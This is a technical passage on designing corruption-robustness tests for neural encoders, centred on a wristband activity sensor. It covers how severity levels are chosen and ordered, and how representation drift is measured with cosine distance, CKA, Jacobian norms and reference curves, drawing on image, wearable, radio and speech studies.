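Even if the corruptions had been matched on PSNR, they would not have been equally difficult. At level 5, patch masking had a PSNR of 11.8 dB and reduced the three classifiers' accuracy from 70–76% on clean photographs to 47–54%. Gaussian noise caused a smaller error, with a PSNR of 13.4 dB, but reduced accuracy to 5–9%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found a similar gap between two kinds of haze. At their highest level, smoke and dust reduced the photographs' contrast almost equally, to 0.048 and 0.049, but one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust.

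Zhang and colleagues say they set the severity levels before evaluating any model. But they also say level 5 had to reduce accuracy clearly without pushing it down to chance, which can only be checked by running a model. If accuracy helped determine the levels, the size of the accuracy loss partly reflects how they were chosen.

Published values of these statistics don't always agree. For level 3 Gaussian noise, Becker and colleagues measured 15.8 dB in COCO photographs, while Zhang and colleagues measured 18.4 dB in the ImageNet-C files and 22.1 dB in the small-image version of the benchmark. At the same noise level, SSIM was 0.97 in the COCO study and 0.34 in the ImageNet-C files. Different photographs are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two groups probably calculated SSIM differently. A test that sets its levels by SSIM should therefore name the software and settings used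 to calculate it.

Similarity statistics are easy to compute and need neither a model nor a field study. They show how large the damage is and reveal odd sequences of severity levels, but they can't establish whether the damage affects anything the task depends on or ever occurs in practice.

### Levels set by human perception

In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) set severity using both the structural similarity index (SSIM) and human judgement. Their benchmark tests programs that estimate motion and depth from stereo video. It uses 20 corruptions at only one level each, because a single model's output on all of them already takes up 2.1 terabytes. They adjusted most corruptions until the SSIM was about 0.7. For noise they went down to about 0.2, because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur, and noise at an equal score would have looked too weak.

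To check these values, they showed people a clean frame beside three versions damaged at different strengths, and asked which looked "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. Across five corruptions and 140 choices, people picked the benchmark's strength 87% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The three strengths were far apart, with SSIMs of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, so the result is good evidence that 0.7 looks more reasonable than the other two, but not that it looks more reasonable than 0.6. If the noise trials used the same three values, the chosen strength for noise was also the harshest option, so people could not pick a stronger one.

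Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced fixed severity levels with parameter values drawn at random from the whole range of each corruption. For every corrupted picture, they calculated visual information fidelity, an estimate of how much of the visible information survives. They defined severity as 1 minus that value, so it runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for one in which nothing is left to see. Unlike a parameter value, this measure takes account of the individual picture. For example, the same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one.

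On this scale, the five ImageNet-C levels of Gaussian blur cover only 56.4% of the range, mostly in the middle. A network that fails at very light or very heavy blur could still pass the standard test.

Shen and colleagues also measured how well people recognize the pictures. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second to some of their 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories, and collected about 70,000 answers on damaged pictures. Such data could define a severity level, for instance as the severity at which people get half the pictures right. However, different types of noise affected the participants in much the same way, while the networks' responses varied with the type, so levels that are equally hard for people can be unequal for a model.

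Human perception is a poor guide for setting the wristband's severity limit, because people don't normally recognise an activity from an acceleration trace. Clinicians do read ECGs, but a limit based on readability would exclude the noisiest recordings of the MIT-BIH noise stress test, in which a good program may still find the beats.

### Levels set by field data

The MIT-BIH test mixes real electrode noise into clean ECGs. To reach a chosen SNR, the software multiplies the noise by

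a = √(signal power ÷ (noise power × 10^(SNR ÷ 10))).

If the signal has power 1 and the recorded noise has power 4, an SNR of 6 dB requires multiplying the noise's amplitude by about 0.25. This scaling preserves the noise's frequencies, bursts and resemblance to abnormal heartbeats, but not its original strength. The test's six levels are therefore chosen SNR values, and they can't show how often a real patient's trace gets as bad as 6 dB.

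The amount of noise at a given signal-to-noise ratio also depends on how signal power is defined. An ECG is nearly flat between beats, so its average power is low. PhysioNet's mixing program instead bases signal power on the height of the main spike in each heartbeat, so a recording labelled 6 dB by this method contains more noise than one labelled 6 dB by average power.

The field evidence is better for missing data. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder on day-long recordings from consumer wearables, with 26 measurements for every minute. None of the 1.6 million such days was complete. On average, 49% of the values were missing, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average in everyday use is higher, because the team had discarded days with more than 80% missing.

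Unlike random masking, these gaps remove whole groups of measurements together for long periods, because a sensor switches itself off to save power, the wearer takes the device off, or software deletes implausible values. They are also harder to fill in. With 80% of the data hidden in random pieces, the model of Xu and colleagues filled them in with a mean squared error of 0.20. The error was 0.26 for a single ten-minute gap, which is 0.7% of a day, and 0.45 for an hour-long gap. Random masking leaves neighbouring minutes and other sensors to work from, while the long gaps presumably removed all the sensors at once. Part of the difference may also come from training, which included random masks at exactly 80%.

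Which sensor fails also matters. When Xu and colleagues removed the accelerometer, the F1 score for detecting anxiety fell by 11%, compared with an average of 0.5% when they removed one of the other sensors.

In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) turned such observations into six masks. Their data come from the iPhones and Apple Watches of 11,894 people, with up to 19 channels and one value per minute. They use the masks to test how well a model fills gaps, but the masks would work equally well for testing an encoder.

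| Mask | What it hides | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30-minute pieces of single channels, half of the data in total | Transmission errors |
| Temporal slice | All channels, in blocks of 30 to 60 minutes | Device taken off or switched off |
| Signal slice | Half of the channels, or all those of one device, for the whole day | Failed sensor or device |
| Sleep gap | All channels except two sleep indicators, while the wearer is in bed or asleep | Watch taken off at night |
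| Workout gap | Heart rate and energy use during workouts | Movement spoiling the reading |
| Intensity failure | Heart rate and energy use when the heart rate exceeds 160 for at least five minutes | Sensor reaching its limit |

The last three depend on what the wearer is doing, and an overall percentage can hide their effect. Suppose a wristband wearer spends 5% of the day running, and the device loses 60% of its samples during runs and none at other times. Only 3% of the day's samples are missing, but the software has to recognise running from 40% of the usual data. A test that masks 3% of samples at random would not reveal this problem.

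Masks of this kind can only hide values that the device recorded. The rule for intensity failure needs a recorded heart rate above 160, so it can't reproduce workouts in which the real sensor had already failed. Schuetz and colleagues also had to infer some of the real gaps, because Apple's health software doesn't mark missing data, and a person sitting still can look the same as a watch lying on a table.

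The share of data missing over a whole day doesn't justify masking the same share of every short window. The formula that Schuetz and colleagues use for the temporal slice gives ten missing blocks per day, which cover about 27% of the day after allowing for overlaps. Ten blocks have at most 20 edges, so at most 20 of the day's 8,640 ten-second windows are partly missing. The rest are either intact or empty. Empty windows don't need an encoder test, only software that detects them and returns no answer.

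Hasan and Peng used photographs of real rain and snow to limit the strength of synthetic versions. They compared these labelled photographs with clean ones to find simple statistics that distinguished them. They chose contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and colour saturation for snow. They then required every level of synthetic rain or snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on those statistics.

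This is a sensible way to rule out absurd settings, and it is easy to apply to sensors. It leaves out the worst tenth of real weather, which may matter most in a safety test. Matching two statistics also doesn't guarantee that the streaks and flakes look real. Hasan and Peng say that their check covers appearance, and that whether models would rank the same in real rain is a separate question.

### Checking that a ladder is ordered

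Each severity level should do more damage than the one before, however the levels are chosen. Becker and colleagues found exceptions in ImageNet-C. By PSNR, frost is slightly weaker at level 5 than at level 3, and a corruption that stretches parts of the image is weaker at level 5 (18.2 dB) than at level 1 (14.4 dB). PSNR is a questionable measure of stretching, because it penalises any shift in position, even one that leaves the object easy to recognise. An apparent reversal can therefore come from the metric as well as from the choice of levels.

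Vinaykumar and Kamasani made the check automatic. For each of their nine corruptions, they specify a measurable quantity and the direction it must move as severity increases. For example, average brightness has to fall as low light gets worse, and the share of hidden pixels has to rise as flood water spreads. The software measures the quantity on the same 20 photographs at all three severity levels and tests whether the average moves in the specified direction.

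Eight corruptions passed, but the ninth, rain, had no suitable measure of severity. Edge strength was considered, but rain streaks add edges while the accompanying blur removes them. The rain levels were instead set by raising every rain parameter from one level to the next and inspecting the pictures by eye.

The check applies to the average, so a single photograph can still be less damaged at level 3 than at level 2. One reason is that each level uses a different random seed. A wristband test can rule this out by reusing the same random numbers at every level. For masking, the software draws one number between 0 and 1 for each sample and masks the sample if its number is below the masking rate. Every sample masked at 10% is then also masked at 30% and 60%. For jitter, the software draws the noise once and multiplies it by a larger factor at each level. In both cases, the damage grows from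 level to level in every window.

Designers should not accept or reject severity levels based on the tested model's own results. Hasan and Peng report that the average counting error rose with severity for all 23 of their corruptions, which is reassuring. But if designers removed any corruption for which error did not rise, they would hide the kind of behaviour that the test is meant to find.

Severity levels can also be in the right order but unrealistic. Vinaykumar and Kamasani define their low-light levels as exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. They say they chose the levels to run from mild to severe and did not fit them to real incidents. Because the levels are in physical units, a rescue team with a light meter can still work out where its own conditions fall.

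### Three tiers for the wristband

A first set of tiers for the wristband might look like this:

| | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples masked | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Gain | within 10% (0.9 to 1.1) | within 30% (0.7 to 1.3) | within 60% (0.4 to 1.6) |
| Jitter | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |

The columns are not balanced, although the round numbers make them look that way. We can see this by converting each level to an SNR using its error power, as before. For a signal with mean zero, setting a fraction p of the samples to zero is equivalent to an SNR of −10 log10 p, and a gain that is wrong by a fraction g is equivalent to −20 log10 g.

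| Equivalent SNR | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10 dB | 5.2 dB | 2.2 dB |
| Gain, at the edge of its range | 20 dB | 10.5 dB | 4.4 dB |
| Jitter | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |

Light masking has the same error power as moderate jitter. In the light tier, masking has ten times the error power of the other two corruptions, while in the severe tier jitter has the most. The masking tiers span 7.8 dB and the jitter tiers span 20 dB. These differences in error power could by themselves make an encoder seem to handle light jitter better than light masking but perform badly under severe jitter.

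It is better to define severity tiers separately for each corruption, report the physical settings and equivalent SNR of each tier, and avoid ranking corruptions by their results in the same tier. If the tiers were matched by SNR, masking would have to remove 1%, 10% and 100% of the samples to equal jitter at 20, 10 and 0 dB, so its severe tier would contain only empty windows. Equal error power would also not make the corruptions equally hard. Patch masking and Gaussian noise differed in difficulty on images even when their error power was the same.

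The conversion assumes that the signal has a mean of zero, or that the software fills gaps with the mean. In the earlier example of an axis with 1 g of gravity and 0.2 g of movement, setting 10% of the raw samples to zero gives an SNR of −4 dB relative to the movement, which is worse than severe jitter.

The gain tiers are also asymmetric. A gain of 0.4 shrinks the signal by a factor of 2.5, but a gain of 1.6 enlarges it by a factor of only 1.6. Standardising each channel of each window would still cancel all of these gains.

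The jitter tiers need one reference activity so that the noise stays fixed in g. If that activity is walking, with a standard deviation of 0.2 g, the three tiers correspond to noise of 0.02, 0.063 and 0.2 g. The severe tier then gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB for the runner in the earlier example and −20 dB for the person sitting almost still.

### Field measurements that would justify the tiers

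For masking, the most useful evidence would be packet logs from wristbands in everyday use. If the packets are numbered, missing ones are easy to identify, and the logs show how much of each ten-second window was lost, how long the gaps were, and whether all three axes failed together. Minute-by-minute data like those of Xu and colleagues are too coarse for this. The developers could then base the tiers on windows that lost some but not all of their data, with the median loss as light, the 90th percentile as moderate and the 99th as severe. They should account for the number of wearers when calculating these percentiles, because even a million windows from 20 people reflect only those people's habits and phones.

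An even better option is to copy real gaps, much as the MIT-BIH recordings reuse real noise. The software would take the pattern of missing samples from a field window and apply it to a clean one. Where possible, it should match the activities, so that gaps from runs are applied to runs. The data around a gap will often show what the wearer was doing.

Gain is easier to measure, because gravity provides a reference. When the wearer keeps still, the combined reading of the three axes should be 1 g. Readings taken at rest from many devices, at different ages and temperatures, would show how far real gains differ from 1. A typical calibration error is probably a few percent, so even the light tier may overstate it. A device with a gain of 0.4 would read 0.4 g at rest, which simple software could catch. Larger errors are more likely to come from a wrong range setting, which often halves or doubles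 the scale exactly. The severe tier, from 0.4 to 1.6, covers halving but not doubling.

For jitter, developers can measure the electronic noise directly by recording from a device lying on a table. As a rough check, they can multiply the noise density, which the sensor's data sheet usually lists, by the square root of the bandwidth. A density of 200 millionths of a g per √Hz over 25 Hz gives 0.001 g, a twentieth of the light tier. For such a sensor, all three jitter tiers would far exceed the electronic noise. Only another source, such as a loose strap or vibration from a bicycle, could justify them, and that noise would not be white. To measure it, developers could have volunteers wear a second, firmly attached sensor next to the wristband and compare the two recordings.

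Until such measurements exist, the three tiers are only increasing parameter settings. Reports should therefore describe a result as "accuracy with 30% of samples masked at random" rather than "accuracy under moderate data loss", because "moderate" implies a comparison with data loss in real wrist recordings, which nobody has yet measured.

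## Measuring how far a representation moves

Once the severity levels are fixed, the next step is to measure how far each one moves the wristband's 128-number representation. Six measures are in common use, and they can give completely different results for the same change.

### Distances for a single input

As before, z is the clean vector and z′ is the corrupted one. The Euclidean distance, ‖z′ − z‖, is the length of the straight line between them. It depends on the scale of the encoder's output. If one encoder's outputs are all ten times another's, its drift is also ten times as large, even though a classifier with weights a tenth the size would give the same answers. Dividing by the length of the clean vector gives the relative distance, ‖z′ − z‖ ÷ ‖z‖, which is the same for both encoders.

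The cosine distance, 1 − (z · z′) ÷ (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), depends only on the angle between the vectors z and z′. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The fraction is the cosine similarity.

Cosine distance does not depend on vector length, so it can miss the effect of amplitude scaling. In a network made only of weight matrices and ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, there are no added constants, so multiplying the input by a positive gain g also multiplies the output by g. A gain of 0.5 then gives z′ = 0.5z. The cosine drift is zero, but the Euclidean drift is half the length of z.

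Whether that drift matters depends on the classifier. Suppose walking's score exceeds sitting's by w · z + b, with w · z = 3 and b = −2, so walking leads by 1. If halving the gain also halves z, the lead becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the prediction changes to sitting, although the cosine drift is zero. Without b, the prediction would stay the same. Most real encoders contain constants and normalisation layers, so their outputs scale with the gain only roughly or not at all.

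Cosine distance also hides changes when all the vectors share a large common part. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second components have opposite signs. Subtracting the average clean vector, here (10, 0), before taking the cosine gives −1. It is hard to interpret a published cosine without knowing whether the vectors were centred this way.

### Measures for a whole set of inputs

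Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the geometry of two sets of representations. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains, it starts from the similarity between every pair of inputs within each set, then compares the two patterns. Put the clean vectors of many windows in the rows of a matrix X and the corrupted ones in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

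CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Measuring the share of variance due to noise requires several corrupted copies of each input. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, passed eight noisy copies of each photograph through a frozen encoder. They calculated the noise share by dividing the variance among copies of the same photograph by the sum of that variance and the variance between the averages for different photographs. For encoders trained with three standard methods, the noise share averaged 0.021 when the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.115 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

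An artificial example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the wristband's clean representations vary along only four of their 128 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, and the classifier uses only those four. The values below are calculated from average powers over many inputs.

| Change to the representations | Cosine similarity | Relative distance | CKA | Noise share | Unchanged classifier |
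|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every vector | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Depends on its constants |
| Rotate every vector by 90° into unused dimensions | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| Add noise of variance 0.25 to each of the 4 used dimensions | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Less accurate |
| Add the same noise to each of the 124 unused dimensions | 0.34 | 2.78 | 0.58 | 0.89 | Unaffected |

The harmless change in the last row has the worst value in three of the four numerical columns. The classifier fails after the rotation, yet the rotation gets a perfect score on both CKA and the noise share.

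CKA is designed to be unaffected by rotation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to compare language models trained on clean and noisy text, and notes that a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1 however far the cosine similarity fell. This makes sense for comparing separately trained models, whose axes are arbitrary, but it makes CKA a poor fit for a corruption test in which the corrupted vectors are passed to an unchanged classifier.

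The last row shows a different weakness. Enough irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives in general form. But CKA barely changes when a corruption destroys information in low-variance directions. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses synthetic 512-dimensional representations in which the 34 largest components hold 90% of the variance. CKA depends on squared variances, and the other 478 components contribute only about 0.03% of their sum. Deleting all 478 would leave CKA at 0.9998, even if a fall detector depended on them.

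The number of inputs matters too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding pure noise to one set can raise the standard CKA score, so it uses a debiased version. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that another popular estimator can instead give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only some stimuli and some neurons. Developers can read all 128 outputs of the wristband's encoder, so their only concern is the limited number of windows.

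Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that stay the same after corruption. With 1,000 windows and k = 10, chance gives about 1%. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* used it to check the CKA results, but found it sensitive to sampling noise and to the choice of k. Overlap also falls when one walking window replaces another as a neighbour, which makes no difference to an activity classifier. If the neighbours are corrupted too, and corruption rotates all the vectors in the same way, the overlap stays at 100%. Looking up each corrupted vector among stored clean ones avoids this problem and matches how a nearest-neighbour classifier would work in the product.

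The noise share is useful because it compares noise with the differences between inputs. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) gives some support for such a ratio. In its experiments, classification accuracy followed the ratio of stable signal to residual variation, not the absolute size of the signal. However, Patil and Wang's calculation doesn't use the clean vector, so if noise moved every representation by the same amount in the same direction, the eight copies would stay together and the noise share would be close to zero.

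Probe accuracy is the only one of the six measures that needs labels. A probe fitted on clean vectors and left unchanged shows how a deployed classifier would perform, while one refitted on corrupted vectors shows how much information survives. After the rotation in the table, the unchanged probe fails but the refitted one loses no accuracy.

The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy*, unrelated to the brain-recording study of the same name, shows why low drift is not a goal in itself. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) applied clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels and measured CKA for 15 frozen encoders. From the mildest level to the harshest, average CKA fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for encoders trained on satellite images and from 0.83 to 0.40 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

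The satellite encoders were more stable but not more accurate. About 14% of their test images had above-median drift and were misclassified with confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the other encoders. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier's confidence stays high because the representation hardly moves. The evidence is only correlational, and the two groups also differ in architecture and training. One encoder, Panopticon, had a high CKA of 0.79 but the lowest rate of such errors, 3%.

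Lehmann and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry appreciable variance. The ratio equals (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², where λ is the variance along each principal direction, so variance split equally among four directions gives 4. On clean images, the ratio was about 13 for the satellite encoders and 31 for the others. Since CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, part of the satellite encoders' apparent stability may come from having their variance concentrated in fewer directions.

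### Drift under small noise

For weak jitter, the size of the drift follows from the encoder's derivatives. The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the wristband it has 128 rows and 1,500 columns. If the noise ε is small,

z′ − z ≈ Jε.

Squaring this gives products of noise samples. Different samples are independent, so their products average to zero, while each sample's own square averages to σ². The result is

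average of ‖z′ − z‖² ≈ σ² ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, here the sum of 192,000 squared entries. If it equals 400, jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average squared drift of 4, or a typical distance of about 2. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, puts the error of the approximation at order σ⁴ for encoders whose Jacobian changes gradually.

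Typical drift should therefore grow in proportion to σ, which means by a factor of 3.16 between the wristband's light and moderate jitter tiers. If it grows by much less, the noise is already too strong for the approximation. Take a single output equal to sin(x), averaged over all values of x. The approximation gives an average squared drift of σ²/2, while the exact value is 1 − e^(−σ²/2):

| σ | Approximation | Exact |
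|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 0.99 |

The exact drift levels off because the output must stay between −1 and 1. Patil and Wang's figures show something similar in real encoders. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the noise power by 25, which under the approximation would have raised the noise share from 0.021 to about 0.35, but it rose only to 0.115. This check is rough because the variance between photographs may also change with noise.

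Rajput proves that the Frobenius norm is the right quantity for this approximation only if the noise has the same variance in every input and is uncorrelated between inputs. For noise with covariance Σ, the average squared drift is the trace of JΣJᵀ, so two noises of equal power, such as white noise and slow noise, can cause very different drift.

Amplitude scaling moves the input only along x, so a small gain error causes a drift of about (g − 1)Jx. For the ReLU network without constants, Jx equals z, in agreement with the earlier result. For an encoder that standardises its input, Jx is zero, so the encoder can have a large Jacobian norm and still be unaffected by gain errors. The approximation usually does not apply to masking, because each masked sample changes by its full value.

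The norm can be estimated without calculating derivatives. Rajput nudges the input 50 times by a step of 0.01, divides each squared change in the representation by the squared step, and averages the results. If each nudge changes only one input, the average must be multiplied by the number of inputs to give the full squared norm. It is simpler to measure the average squared drift under very weak jitter and divide it by σ².

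A small Jacobian norm does not guarantee a good representation. Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave a Jacobian norm of 34.58, and training against adversarial perturbations reduced it to 2.99. But the ratio of the average distance within a class to the average distance between class centres worsened from 1.09 to 1.35. Scale may explain part of the drop in the norm, since dividing every output by ten also divides the norm by ten without making the encoder more robust.

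### A reference curve for jitter

Some drift is unavoidable even if the encoder does nothing to the noise. Consider an encoder that only preserves angles, for example by passing the input through unchanged. In a long window, random noise is almost at right angles to the signal. The dot product of the clean and noisy inputs is then about ‖x‖², and the squared length of the noisy input is about ‖x‖² + ‖ε‖². The cosine similarity is therefore

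1 ÷ √(1 + 10^(−SNR/10)).

The same reasoning gives √(1 − p) when a random share p of the samples becomes zero, and exactly 1 for any positive gain. For the wristband's three tiers, and a signal with mean zero, the reference cosine similarities are:

| | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter at 20, 10 and 0 dB | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.707 |
| 10%, 30% and 60% of samples masked | 0.949 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
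| Gain, anywhere in the range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At −10 dB, the value for jitter falls to 0.302. An encoder above the curve suppresses noise more than it suppresses the signal, and an encoder below it does the reverse. If the input has a constant offset, however, the curve must be calculated from the total power instead of the power of the movement. With gravity at 1 g and both movement and jitter at 0.2 g, the raw cosine is 0.98 instead of 0.71.

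*Beyond Raw IQ* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026) offers a direct comparison with the curve. Swarup and Hiremath trained an encoder to compress radio signals from 2,048 numbers to 16, so that a small classifier could recognise which of 11 modulation schemes (ways of encoding data on a radio wave) the transmitter had used. They compared signals at nine noise levels with a reference at 30 dB.

At −10 dB, the raw signal had a cosine similarity of 0.3018 with the reference, almost exactly the predicted 0.302. This confirms that the noise had the stated strength but does not test the encoder. The learned representation scored 0.8189, which the raw signal would reach at about 3 dB. Using a slightly noisy reference makes little difference, because noise at 30 dB lowers the expected cosine by only 0.05%.

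By this measure, the encoder gained about 13 dB. Accuracy looked much less impressive, averaging 21.6% over five training runs at −10 dB, compared with 56.9% at 30 dB and 9% for guessing. Even at high SNR, the F1 score for QPSK, a common modulation scheme, was only 28%. Swarup and Hiremath note that a representation can stay geometrically stable while the classifier confuses classes that lie close together.

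Whether 0.82 is high also depends on how similar the representations of different clean signals are. If the representations of two unrelated signals typically had a cosine similarity of 0.8, noise at −10 dB would have moved a representation about as far as replacing the signal with an unrelated one. The study does not report that similarity.

### Repeated recordings as a yardstick

A cosine distance of 0.05 may be trivial for one encoder and large for another. The drift can be interpreted by comparing it with a change whose meaning is already clear, such as the difference between two recordings of the same person doing the same thing.

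Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, built such a yardstick for speech. They tested eight frozen speech encoders from the HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper families. Each encoder produces one vector per short frame of sound. They averaged these vectors over each recording and measured cosine distance at the last layer. Distances for wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust were about a thousand times smaller than for the other encoders, and they left it out of the drift results because its comparisons were numerically unstable. This case illustrates that a raw distance means little by itself.

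The scale for judging distances between representations came from recordings of 24 actors who repeated the same sentences in different emotional styles. The lower mark was the smallest average distance between repeated takes in one style. The upper mark was the largest average distance between two styles, and that pair always included strongly fearful speech. The upper mark was 6.5 to 8.2 times the lower one, depending on the encoder.

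Added sound could move a representation as far as saying the sentence again (the lower mark), even when it was quieter than the recordings' estimated background. Continuous white noise, pink noise or a chord in the pauses reached this mark at 24 to 34 dB below the background for the five self-supervised encoders, and at 4 to 18 dB below it for the two Whisper encoders.

To test whether drift predicted a loss of task performance, Kovalev and Manocha trained classifiers on clean audio for four tasks: recognising a spoken command, recognising emotion, verifying a speaker's identity and transcribing speech. They added white noise and six recorded sounds, such as church bells and a clock tick, throughout each recording. They ranked the seven sounds by drift and by loss of performance. The table gives the rank correlation between drift and performance loss, averaged over the four tasks.

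| | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on the task's own recordings | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Share of time the sound is present | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Level at which drift reaches the lower mark | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Level at which drift reaches the upper mark | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Drift did better than duration alone, though the rankings cover only seven sounds. The SNR covered only the moments when a sound was present, so longer sounds also carried more energy, which probably explains part of the agreement. The lower mark was a poor guide to harm because it shows when drift exceeds what ordinary repetition produces, and a task can tolerate much more drift than that.

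The relationship between drift and harm to task performance reversed when Kovalev and Manocha moved the same sounds between speech and pauses. At 30 dB, sounds caused more drift in pauses than during speech for nearly every combination of sound and encoder. But performance on command recognition, speaker verification and transcription usually fell more when the sound overlapped the speech. At 20 dB, continuous or nearly continuous sounds raised the transcription error rate by 5.6 percentage points during speech and 0.5 points during pauses.

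The pauses in these recordings were about half as long as the speech, so sounds in the pauses carried about half the energy, yet they caused more drift. This difference in energy seems far too small to explain an elevenfold difference in transcription errors. The reversal did not occur in every case. For emotion at 20 dB, sounds during speech did more harm than sounds in the pauses in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. At some louder levels, sounds during speech caused both more drift and more harm.

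Drift can therefore rank similar corruptions that affect the whole input, but it can put corruptions of different parts of the input in the wrong order. For the wristband, this is a reason not to use drift to compare noise during a step with noise while the arm is still. A reference scale for drift would be easy to build. Its lower point could be the distance between windows from one person walking at a steady pace, and its upper point the distance between that person's walking and running.

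### Drift that a task ignores

As noted earlier, a linear classifier ignores some directions of drift, which can explain the reversal. Suppose the clean vector is (3, 4) and a score is w · z with w = (1, 0), so the score depends only on the first number in the representation. The table compares two changes of equal length.

| | Corrupted vector | Distance | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
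| No change | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Orthogonal to w | (3, 0) | 4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Along w | (−1, 4) | 4 | 0.63 | −1 |

The change along w reverses the sign of the score, while the orthogonal change has no effect on the score despite slightly more cosine drift. Noise in pauses may mostly resemble the orthogonal change. Kovalev and Manocha leave that test for future work, though it needs only the drift vectors and the classifier's weights.

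Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, looked for the main directions of drift in image classifiers. They subtracted the clean representations of blood-cell images from those of 55 corrupted versions (11 corruptions at five levels). In a network with standard training, 11 of the 512 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in these differences. They then removed the main drift directions, estimated on separate images, from the corrupted representations and passed the result to the unchanged linear classifier.

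Removing the drift raised accuracy substantially. This would not have happened if the drift had been entirely orthogonal to the classifier's weights, so part of it must have been harmful. The gain also shows that other directions still held useful information about the cell type. Drift of this kind is easier to repair than drift that has destroyed the information.

### Pooling and layer-by-layer profiles

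Many encoders produce a vector for each short piece of the input, or patch, and average these vectors into one, a step known as pooling. If the wristband's encoder uses half-second patches, a ten-second window gives 20 vectors. Suppose corruption moves each vector it affects by a distance d. If it affects only one, the pooled vector moves by d/20. If it moves all 20 in unrelated directions, the pooled vector moves by about d/√20, or 0.22d. If it moves all 20 in the same direction, the pooled vector moves by d.

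Pooling explains part of Kovalev and Manocha's reversal, because their average included pauses that a transcription system largely ignores. But when they pooled only speech frames whose own audio contained no added sound, the median drift was still 28% of the drift over all frames. The encoders combine information across time, so noise in a pause also alters the representation of nearby speech. This effect weakened with distance from the noise and levelled off at about 200 milliseconds.

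The choice of layer changes the result too. The task classifiers in the speech study used a learned weighted sum of all layers instead of the last one. For white noise at 20 dB in the command recordings, drift from pause noise was 2.4 times the drift from speech noise at the last layer, but 1.7 times in the weighted sum. A test should therefore measure drift in the vector that the classifier receives.

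Measuring drift in the other layers can help locate a problem. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, computed drift after every block of a vision transformer. At each layer, they divided the average distance between clean and corrupted vectors by the average length of the clean vectors. Without that division, layers with longer vectors would dominate the profile.

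They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severity levels each, to the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Over these 75 conditions, drift averaged across the layers had a correlation of 0.73 with classification error. Both rise with severity, which inflates the correlation, but it was still 0.63 with severity held fixed. On ImageNet-C, the correlation was 0.78 overall and 0.53 with severity held fixed. As in the speech study, these correlations compare averages for whole conditions, so they don't show that drift can identify which individual photographs a model will misclassify.

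*The Shape of Noise* uses layer profiles to find where a vision network amplifies or suppresses a corruption, and reports that the pattern depends on the architecture. For the wristband, the profile should start at the raw input, where a gain of 0.5 gives a relative distance of 0.5. If the distance drops to zero straight after standardisation, the preprocessing removed the gain error. If it is still 0.5 at the encoder's input and falls only in later layers, the encoder suppressed the error, and a change to the encoder's weights could undo that protection.

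## Running the test across severity levels and reporting it

Once the severity levels and the drift measure are fixed, the test requires one pass over the clean test windows and another for each corruption at each level. Only the corruption and its severity should differ between passes.

### Fixing the encoder, the probe and the people

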